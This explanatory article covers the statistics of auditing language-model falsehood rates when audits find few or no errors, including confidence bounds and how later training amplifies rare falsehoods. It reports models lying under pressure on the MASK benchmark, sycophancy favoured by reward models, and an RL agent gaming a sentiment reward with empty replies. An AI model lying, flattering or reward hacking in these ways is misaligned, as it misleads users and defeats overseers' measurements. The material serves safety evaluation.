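# Estimating how often a language model states falsehoods when audits find few or none

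## What is a model's falsehood rate, and what does an audit measure?

A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a reply, the answer. Its falsehood rate is the probability that its answer to a prompt drawn from a stated distribution contains at least one untrue statement, whatever the cause. Developers and outside testers cannot determine this probability by inspecting the model, so they estimate it with an audit. They collect a finite set of prompts and answers, and a grader (a person, another model or a fixed procedure) labels each answer true or false. The usual estimate of the rate is the share of answers labeled false. When that share is zero, the estimate is also zero, and it is much less clear what the testers have learned.

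Suppose a developer is deciding whether to use a model as a reference model. Later training penalizes a new model for moving away from the reference model, so the reference model's faults can affect more than one model. The developer draws 3,000 prompts, samples one answer to each and passes all the answers to a grader, who marks none as false. The developer must now decide whether to trust the model on the basis of this clean audit. The model's falsehood rate may be zero, but it may also be 1 in 100,000, in which case nearly every audit of this size would also be clean. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about the company's alignment tests, which cover far more than falsehoods. It states that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

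### The rate and what it depends on

Write D for the distribution of prompts and q(x) for the probability that an answer sampled in reply to the prompt x is false. The falsehood rate p is the average of q(x) over the prompts, each weighted by how often it turns up:

p = Σ D(x) · q(x), summed over all prompts x.

Both the prompt and the model's answer to it are random. The formula also shows that a model has no single falsehood rate, because p depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model answers everyday questions falsely once in 100,000 times and obscure ones once in 100 times. If 1% of the prompts are obscure, p is about 1.1 in 10,000, and 3,000 answers have a 72% chance of containing no falsehood. If 20% are obscure, p for the same model is about 20 in 10,000, and that chance drops to about 0.25%.

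The second source of chance is how the model generates its answer. It writes one token, a word or fragment of a word, at a time. For every possible next token, the network computes a score called the logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The probability of a token with logit z is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose a single token determines whether an answer is true or false, only two tokens are possible, and the true one has a logit 5 higher than the false one. At T = 1 the model gives the false answer about once in 150 tries, and at T = 0.5 about once in 22,000. At T = 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, so it never gives the false answer. If the false token has the higher logit, lowering the temperature makes the false answer more common, and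 at T = 0 the model gives it every time.

The network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the prompt and the logits. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small models whose last list of activations holds 512 numbers. A fixed matrix turns these into 48,262 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Activations matter for later methods because they vary from prompt to prompt even when the visible answers are all correct.

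The rate also depends on the grader's standard. The official poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was 11.4%. If a model answers "about 11%", a strict grader may call the answer false and a lenient one may call it true, without either making a mistake. Published rates depend on such choices. The internal factuality test in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* counts claims that are unsupported or fabricated, and an unsupported claim may still be true. Grok 4.6 has a rate of 1.7% on that test. Its rate is 0.04% on a separate test of whether it drops a correct answer when the user confidently states a wrong one. The two tests use different prompts and grading, so neither figure can replace the other.

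The rate also depends on the unit counted. If an answer contains k claims and each is independently false with probability c, the answer is false with probability 1 − (1 − c)^k. Aigazine, a news site reporting on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, gives rates of 0.8% for incorrect claims and 5.8% for responses with at least one major error. Seven or eight independent claims per response would be enough to produce this difference, although the two figures may define errors differently. The rate is higher still for longer units. If 1 in 10,000 answers is false, about 1 in 500 conversations of twenty independent answers contains a falsehood. Auditors can also count prompts, marking a prompt as failing if any of, say, a hundred sampled answers to it is false. The developer in the example counts answers, one per prompt.

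Anyone counting false answers must also decide how to treat answers that commit to nothing. "I don't know" is not a falsehood, so a model can lower its falsehood rate by abstaining, and its rate can rise when it abstains less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions that it must answer from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its falsehood rate per question rose on that test, while its net accuracy score stayed within the error bars of Mythos 5's score.

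### Honest errors and lies

A model can state a falsehood by mistake or dishonestly. Suppose a model always answers 15% when asked plainly and repeatedly for the 2020 poverty rate, and then puts 15% in a press statement. The statement is false, but this is a mistake rather than dishonesty, because the statement is consistent with everything else the model outputs on the subject. Now suppose another model answers 11.4% whenever it is asked plainly, but writes 4% when instructed to make a government look good. The 4% answer is dishonest because it contradicts what the model itself represents as true. Nearly all dishonest answers are also falsehoods. The exception is when what the model represents as true is wrong, and an answer that contradicts it happens to be true.

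A grader with a reference book can find that both of these press statements are false, but telling them apart requires knowing what the model represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known procedure for finding this out. It uses 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the poverty rate was above 5%. The model first receives a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal. Separately, it is asked a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it is also asked two indirect questions, whose answers should fit the direct one if the model has a stable belief. A second language model acts as judge and converts each reply into a value of the proposition ("above", "not above", or no clear position), and a program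 compares the values. The example counts as a lie if the statement under pressure differs from the belief, but not if the model dodges the question or its neutral replies disagree with one another.

"Belief" here means only an answer the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure. Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie also requires the model to intend that the receiver accept the statement. They tried to build this intent into the situations, but their procedure does not test for it.

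Among ten prominent models, Ren and colleagues report lie rates from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to contradict those beliefs more often under pressure (the correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60). An audit made up of plain factual questions would have detected the gain in accuracy but missed the decline in honesty.

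Scores have since risen. The top honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, is about 96%, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its standard mode. The score is 1 minus the lie rate, so it counts evasions and cases where the model has no belief as honest. Scale Labs says these make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses. Not every new model has improved, though. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, because it more often follows an operator's instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

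None of these percentages measures how often a model lies in ordinary use. The MASK prompts were developed adversarially against seven models from 2024 to find situations that made them lie, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a personal replication project, warns against reading the results as honesty in deployment. The lie rate depends on the distribution D, just as the rate of factual errors does. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, that model had an honesty rate of 95.4% on MASK and 80.0% on questions that contain a false premise.

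### One set of statistics, two grading problems

Once every answer has a label, testers calculate the rate and its confidence bounds the same way for falsehoods and for dishonest answers. The grader marks each answer 1 if it has the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and the testers add up the ones and divide by the number of answers to get the rate.

To label an answer false, a grader needs the answer and the facts. To label it dishonest, the grader also needs to know what the model believes. The MASK procedure uses five extra queries to establish this for each yes-or-no proposition, which would mean 15,000 queries for the developer's 3,000 answers if each contained just one proposition. Even then the label may be wrong. Ren and colleagues' automated pipeline matched their hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also found that MASK honesty scores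 fall when the grader sees only a model's final response and not the reasoning before it.

Even a perfect judge would not remove all of the difficulty, because a model that says something false may be playing a role rather than lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK example in which the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, which MASK would count as a lie. But the reply also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a short story would, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was treating the situation as real. Most of the models they questioned rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than instructions collected from real users. Ren and colleagues had tried to exclude obvious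 role-play, and they report that models, when asked afterwards, acknowledged having lied. That is some evidence for their labels, though a model that was playing a role would also agree that its statements were untrue. SpaceXAI's version of the test no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. On that version, the dishonesty rate was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, and neither rate is comparable with a score under the original rule.

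A prompt can also change the belief that a grader needs to compare the model's statement with. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. This didn't happen when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it represented as true about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a falsehood but not a lie, and a neutral question in a separate conversation would not have shown what the model believed in this one.

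For the developer with the clean audit, counting falsehoods is therefore more practical than counting lies. If the grader is right that none of the 3,000 answers is false, then none is a lie either, except for the occasional lie that happens to be true. The developer can conclude this without determining what the model believes.

### Rates too low to show up

If a model's falsehood rate is p and its answers are independent, the chance that 3,000 answers contain no falsehood is (1 − p)^3000.

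| Falsehood rate | Expected falsehoods in 3,000 answers | Chance of a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.000003 | 99.9997% |

A clean audit is fairly strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, but it is almost no help in choosing between the last two rows. Those rates differ by a factor of 10,000, while the chance of a clean audit differs by only three percentage points. To find one falsehood, the developer would have to run the whole audit 33 times, on average, at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and more than 300,000 times at 1 in a billion.

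Wu and Hilton state the problem for any yes-or-no property of a model's output. Sampling works while the probability is larger than about 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Far below that, the sample average is almost always 0, so in practice it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Their experiments tested a much simpler property than truth, which was whether a small model at temperature 0 picks one particular token next. To learn the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts for each prompt distribution. This was feasible because checking which token came out takes almost no work, whereas someone has to check each of the developer's answers against the facts.

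## How low does the falsehood rate have to be?

The developer could ignore a falsehood rate of 1 in 100,000 for some purposes. Whether it matters depends on how many answers the model will give and how strongly later training will favor high-scoring answers.

### How many answers the model will give

If a model gives N independent answers, each with probability p of being false, the expected number of falsehoods is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a rate of 0.1%, a million answers contain 1,000 falsehoods on average. A rate almost this high is still consistent with the developer's audit, which found no falsehoods, as the next section explains.

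The two formulas give different targets. A developer who can tolerate ten falsehoods in a million answers needs a rate of 1 in 100,000, while one who wants a 95% chance of no falsehoods in the same number of answers needs a rate of about 1 in 20 million. The stricter target makes sense when a single false answer could do serious damage and nobody would catch it in time.

A million answers is also a small number for a widely used model. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that might process billions of queries a day. A model that gives a billion answers a day and states a falsehood in 1 of every 20 million would state 50 falsehoods a day.

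Models also produce many answers during training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that four weeks of training for one model generated over 100 million rollouts (complete attempts at a task). A fault that appears once in a million rollouts would occur about 100 times in a run of that size, and training could reinforce it each time.

### How later training multiplies a small rate

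In reinforcement learning, the training software samples answers from a model, gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. The penalty for moving away from the reference model usually depends on the KL divergence between the two models. For one prompt, write π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of giving the answer y, and π(y) for the new model's probability:

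KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over all answers y.

The divergence, measured in nats, is zero when the two models have the same probabilities. It grows when the new model often gives answers that were rare under the reference model. If the new model always gives one answer that had a probability of 1 in 22,026 under the reference model, the divergence is ln 22,026, or about 10 nats.

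Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write down the objective that many training methods share, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The number β is the price of one nat in units of reward, so a small β means a weak penalty. The best possible model under this objective has

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

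where r(y) is the reward for the answer y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. Differentiate the objective with respect to π(y), require the probabilities to sum to 1, and set the result to zero. This gives ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

Now suppose that every true answer to a prompt earns the reward r and every false answer earns r + Δ. The total probability of false answers becomes proportional to p · exp((r + Δ)/β), and that of true answers to (1 − p) · exp(r/β). Dividing one by the other cancels r:

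new odds of a falsehood = old odds · exp(Δ/β).

The odds are the probability of a falsehood divided by the probability of a true answer. When falsehoods are rare, the odds nearly equal the falsehood rate, so at first the rate also grows by a factor of about exp(Δ/β).

| Reference model's falsehood rate | After training, Δ/β = 5 | Δ/β = 10 | Δ/β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | 99.7% |
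| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.000015% | 0.0022% | 0.33% |

To expect no more than one falsehood in N answers from the trained model, the developer needs a reference model with a falsehood rate of about exp(−Δ/β)/N. For a million answers, that rate is 1 in 150 million if Δ/β is 5, and 1 in 22 billion if it is 10.

The developer rarely knows Δ in advance but may know the range of the reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that if rewards lie between −B and B, the optimum changes any answer's probability by at most a factor of exp(2B/β). With rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000.

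Measured increases have been smaller than that, though they come from models that already misstated things often. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports how often a model made explicitly positive claims about a feature whose true value was negative or unknown. Training on human feedback raised the share from 11.8% to 67.9% when the value was negative and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it was unknown. The odds rose by factors of about 16 and 21, equivalent to a Δ/β of roughly 3. If the same factors held for rare falsehoods, which nobody has shown, they would raise a rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 0.2%.

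The factor also varies a lot with the source of the reward. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. For one model, Qwen3-8B, a measure of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 57% when the audience members had biographies. When they had only demographic profiles, it rose by 8.5%, which is within the variation between runs.

### What a KL budget allows

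Some developers fix a maximum KL divergence, a budget, rather than a price per nat. The budget limits the new falsehood rate p′ whatever the reward is, because of this inequality:

p′ · ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref).

The left side is the binary KL divergence, which compares only the chances of "false" and "true". *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes a short proof of the general rule behind the inequality. The full divergence equals the binary term, plus p′ times the divergence among the false answers, plus 1 − p′ times the divergence among the true ones. The last two terms can't be negative, so dropping them leaves the inequality. When the reward depends only on whether an answer is false, both terms are zero at the optimum, and the new rate equals the limit.

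The table gives the smallest number of nats that could produce each new rate.

| Reference model's falsehood rate | To reach 1% false | To reach 50% false | To make every answer false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.15 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

Cutting the reference model's falsehood rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raises the KL divergence needed to reach a 50% falsehood rate by only 2.3 nats. For a 1% target, the increase is less than a twentieth of a nat. A developer who relies on a KL budget therefore gets little added protection from even a large improvement in the reference model, unless the budget is already tight.

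The budget that matters is the total for the whole answer. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to make every answer false from a starting rate of 1 in 10,000. Averaging over prompts can also hide a large change. An average of 0.01 nats allows 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand if the others don't change at all.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested what a model does with such a budget. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a chat. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. A sentiment classifier set the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies were. An ordinary penalty per token didn't work well. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong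 enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the agent a hard limit of either 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token chat.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. If the student also replied with nothing, the classifier scored that reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward each time. Most of the 20 nats were used in the first few replies, because once a chat contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. The agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral's better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

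This experiment measured silence rather than false statements, but the same thing could happen with a false story. The first false sentence may be very unlikely under the reference model, but once it is there, the sentences that keep the story consistent may be quite likely. The first false sentence would then use most of the budget.

A limit of this kind also applies only relative to the current reference model, which developers sometimes replace during training. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies one series of models, ProRL, whose training periodically resets the reference. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which deals with a different type of generative model, points out that the exponential tilt can accumulate over repeated updates of the reference. Two stages with Δ/β = 5 each have the same effect as one stage with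 Δ/β = 10, so they would raise a rate of 1 in 10,000 to 69%.

### Picking the best of n answers

A developer can also optimize without any training by using best-of-n selection, which samples n answers to a prompt from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. If n is 1,000 and the falsehood rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that a batch contains at least one falsehood is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%. If the reward always ranks false answers above true ones, about 9.5% of the answers users see will be false, roughly 950 times the original rate.

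No reward could raise the falsehood rate above that, since best-of-n can only return a falsehood that is already in the batch. More generally, best-of-n can make any kind of answer at most n times as likely. A reference model that states falsehoods a hundredth as often therefore helps far more here than under a KL budget. At a rate of 1 in a million, only about 0.1% of batches contain a falsehood.

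Researchers often describe best-of-n by its KL divergence, which many papers had treated as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, with two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

For n = 1,000, the formula gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning with the same nominal divergence could raise the falsehood rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 70%, roughly seven times the 9.5% for best-of-1,000.

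### When the rate does not rise

These increases occur only when the reward favours falsehoods. If true and false answers receive the same reward, Δ is zero and the rate doesn't change. If false answers receive less, the same formula gives a lower rate. With Δ/β = −5, a rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to about 1 in 1.5 million.

The falsehood rate can rise even when false answers earn less reward on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition for answers with unequal rewards. The factor exp(Δ/β) becomes the average of exp(r/β) over the false answers divided by the same average over the true answers, and the rate rises only if this ratio is above 1. Because the exponential grows so fast, a few high-scoring falsehoods can dominate the average for false answers. If 99% of false answers earn β less than the true ones and 1% earn 10β more,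 false answers earn less on average, but their odds rise about 220-fold.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often rewards favour agreeing with a user's mistake, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, best-of-n selection then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The questions were chosen to elicit agreement, so the share may well be lower for ordinary prompts, but 30 to 40% is far too large for a developer to assume that rewards favour true answers.

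Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase. A developer could penalize falsehoods in the same way, but the training software would need to detect them reliably, and training would then favour any falsehoods the software missed.

A rate can also stay low because the behaviour never occurs during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a task where a model chooses between a key, which usually works, and a hammer, which is occasionally the better choice. When the model chose the hammer rarely enough, training kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. By the same logic, a falsehood that appears once in a billion rollouts would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a training run of 100 million.

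Studies of reasoning models also suggest that training seldom promotes very unlikely outputs. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the points where reinforcement learning had changed next-token probabilities most. Of the tokens that became most likely at those points, only about 5% had started with a probability below 1% under one training method, and almost none had under another. Wu and colleagues counted solved questions and found that one ProRL model solved 48 that its base model had failed in every one of at least 1,024 attempts, but no longer solved 175 that the base model had solved.

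Both results come from training for correct answers, so they are weak evidence about a reward that favours false ones. The 48 questions also show that an output too rare to appear in a thousand samples can still appear after training. A behaviour can also do harm on prompts where it was never rewarded. Reflection AI trained a model on tasks where it had to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations.

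### Why an exact zero would be different

If the reference model's falsehood rate were exactly zero, this amplification could not happen. Multiplying odds of zero by exp(Δ/β) leaves zero, and best-of-n would have no falsehood to select. Any new rate above zero would make the KL divergence infinite, which no finite budget allows. But at a rate of 1 in a billion, a budget of 21 nats is enough to make every answer false.

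As Wu and colleagues note, ordinary language models give every finite answer a probability above zero, because the standard conversion of finite logits into probabilities does so for every token. Developers can reduce some of these probabilities to zero by restricting the sampling. Reflection AI used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability, in this case 99%. But nucleus sampling works on one token at a time, so it might not remove any token from a false answer made of ten tokens that each have a probability of 10%, even though the whole answer has a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

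Careful training data would not bring the rate to zero either. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized reference model that learns by imitating a trusted person. The model predicts by taking a weighted average over hypotheses about how the person behaves. For each hypothesis, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns the most reward. Until the event, both predict the person's behaviour equally well, so more examples of good behaviour can't lower the weight of the second relative to the first. That relative weight depends on how much longer a description the second needs. If the reward and the event are simple to describe, a modest KL budget allows a switch to the reward-maximizing behaviour, even if the person would never have behaved that way.

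No real model learns in this ideal way, and Cohen and colleagues say their experiment supports parts of the argument rather than the theorem. They propose a more cautious reference model that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. With the remaining probability, it requests help from a person. If the trusted person never takes an action and the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, this model gives that action zero probability. They had no practical way to compute this model and left open how to approximate it.

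## What does an audit that finds no falsehoods prove?

If an audit of 3,000 answers finds no falsehoods, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the model's falsehood rate is at most about 0.10%, or 1 in 1,000. The audit doesn't rule out any lower rate, including zero. These results assume that the answers are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. The next section drops both assumptions.

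### The highest rate that fits a clean audit

The chance of a clean audit of n answers, (1 − p)^n, falls as the falsehood rate p rises. The developer chooses a small probability δ, such as 5%, and finds the rate at which a clean audit would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)^n = δ.

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the upper confidence bound:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0998%. If the true rate were any higher, an audit of this size would find at least one falsehood more than 95% of the time. With δ = 0.01, or 99% confidence, the bound is 0.153%.

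A shortcut gives almost the same figures. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about −ln(δ)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 99% bound is roughly 4.6/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for samples above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who report operations with no deaths or complications. At n = 30 the rule gives 10%, compared with 9.5% from the exact formula.

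The rule became well known through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of its examples, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) reuse in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compares an old and a new contrast agent used in radiology. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167. The 95% upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, so we can't conclude from this that the new agent is safer. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

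The developer can also use the formula to plan an audit. Ruling out a falsehood rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean answers, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Showing that a model meets the targets from the previous section would take 60 million clean answers for a rate of 1 in 20 million, and about 66 billion for 1 in 22 billion, the target when later training strongly favours falsehoods.

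Generating that many answers is expensive, and checking them usually costs more. If a person needs five minutes to check one answer, checking 3 million takes 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years.

### When the audit finds a falsehood

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, give a method that also covers audits with failures. Suppose the grader finds k falsehoods among n answers. The upper confidence bound is the rate p at which k or fewer falsehoods would have probability δ:

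Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. When k is 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, and the equation gives the bound for a clean audit. For larger k, a computer solves the equation numerically.

| Falsehoods found in 3,000 answers | Share of answers | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
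| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

Finding a single falsehood raises the bound by about 60%, while the estimated rate jumps from zero to 1 in 3,000. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* explains the difference by distinguishing absolute from relative error. After a clean audit, an estimate of zero probably has a small absolute error, within 0.1 percentage points of the truth, but its relative error is infinite if the true rate is above zero. The previous section's calculations depend on the relative error because training multiplies the existing rate.

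Insisting on a clean audit can also lead a developer to reject good models. Suppose the aim is to rule out a falsehood rate of 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 answers, and the model's true rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required. The model has only a 74% chance of passing. If the developer decides beforehand to accept up to one falsehood, the audit needs about 47,400 answers to support the same claim, and the model's chance of passing rises to 92%.

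### What 95% confidence means

Clopper and Pearson define confidence in terms of repeated samples. If the developer audited the same model many times and calculated a bound each time, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the audits. The 95% describes the method over all those audits, including those that find falsehoods. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below 0.10%.

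The difference matters most when an audit finds no falsehoods. Suppose a model's falsehood rate is 0.2%. Most audits of it find several falsehoods and produce a bound above 0.2%. About 1 audit in 400 finds none, and the developer then calculates a bound of 0.10%, which is too low. Every audit that finds no falsehoods in this model gives the same wrong bound, but such audits are rare enough that the method still meets its stated confidence level.

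A developer who audits many models and keeps whichever one passes is more likely to get a clean audit by luck. If twenty models each state falsehoods at a rate of 0.1%, and each is audited on 3,000 independent statements, there is a 64% chance that at least one audit finds no falsehoods.

Starting again after a falsehood causes a similar problem. If the true rate is 0.1%, a developer who resets the count after each falsehood will reach a run of 3,000 clean answers after about 19,000 answers on average, so the developer must count the earlier falsehoods too. Stopping before the first falsehood is safer. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* simulates an inspector who tests products until the first defect and then applies the rule of three to the clean run before it. About 95% of the resulting bounds were high enough, and more than 99.7% were when the inspector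 stopped halfway through the run. The bound is too low only if the clean run is longer than 3/p, where p is the true defect rate, and a run that long has a probability of about 5%. The inspector can therefore stop at any point before the first defect.

Exact bounds are often more cautious than their stated confidence level suggests. For any true rate below 0.0998%, the developer's bound is right every time, because no audit of 3,000 answers can give a lower one. At a true rate of 1 in a billion, the bound is about a million times the true rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the choice between exact and approximate intervals as a trade-off. An exact interval covers the truth at least as often as stated, which is why some regulators require one, but it is generally wider than an approximate interval.

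The label can also refer to two different calculations. A one-sided 95% bound allows a 5% chance of error on the high side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side, so after a clean audit of 3,000 answers its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/3000), or 0.12%. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that a two-sided interval after a zero count really gives 97.5% confidence. The error can only be on the high side, because the interval's lower end is zero and no rate can be lower. With one falsehood in 3,000, the true rate could lie beyond either end of the two-sided interval, which runs from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

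Whichever version the developer uses, the bound is a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, they calculated a chance of about 2% that she had the disorder. An average based on everything they knew about the test gave about 5%, so the supposedly cautious bound made the danger look smaller.

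Treating the reference model's upper bound as its actual rate could also hide damage from training. If a later model gives two falsehoods in 3,000 answers, its measured rate of 0.07% looks like an improvement on the bound of 0.10%, even though the reference model's true rate may have been 0.001%.

Combining bounds from the rule of three also causes problems. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism in each bound accumulates. Suppose the developer has one clean audit of 3,000 everyday questions and another of 3,000 obscure ones, and expects users to ask equal numbers of each. Averaging the two bounds gives 0.10%, but the 6,000 answers together support a bound of 0.05%.

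### How likely the next answers are to be true

A developer would usually rather know the probability that the next million answers will contain no falsehoods, which confidence bounds don't give. Calculating it requires a prior, a probability distribution over the rate of falsehoods that describes what the developer believed before the audit. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance of finding no falsehoods in n audited answers at that rate, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. This gives the posterior, which describes what the developer should believe after the audit.

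A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Under this prior, after n clean answers, the chance that the next m are also clean is

∫ (1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. When m equals n, this is almost exactly one half. After 3,000 clean answers, the developer should expect another 3,000 to be clean with a probability of 50%, and a million with a probability of 0.3%.

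The uniform prior also gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues show that the prior isn't neutral, despite this agreement. It gives even odds that the rate is above 50%, which is implausible for a model good enough to audit. Statisticians also use other priors to represent ignorance, such as the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. The choice of prior affects the estimate a great deal when the audit finds no failures, but hardly at all when it finds many.

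| Prior belief about the falsehood rate | Chance that the next 3,000 answers are clean | Chance that the next million are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 50% | 0.3% |
| Jeffreys prior | 71% | 5.5% |
| Half on exactly zero, half uniform | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Half on exactly zero, half on 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 51% |

All four rows use the same clean audit of 3,000 answers. In the third row, a clean audit is certain if the rate is zero but has only a 1 in 3,001 chance under the uniform half of the prior, so the odds in favour of zero rise from 1:1 to 3,001:1. This is weaker evidence for a perfect model than it looks, because the audit mostly rules out rates, such as 10% or 50%, that were never plausible. The last row replaces the uniform half with a rate of 1 in 100,000. A model with that rate would have a clean audit 97% of the time, so the probability of a perfect model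 rises only from 50% to 51%.

A developer would also have to justify putting half of the prior on a rate of exactly zero, which is hard to do for a model with ordinary sampling. A rate of 1 in a trillion would be just as good as zero for the next million answers, though not for a reference model.

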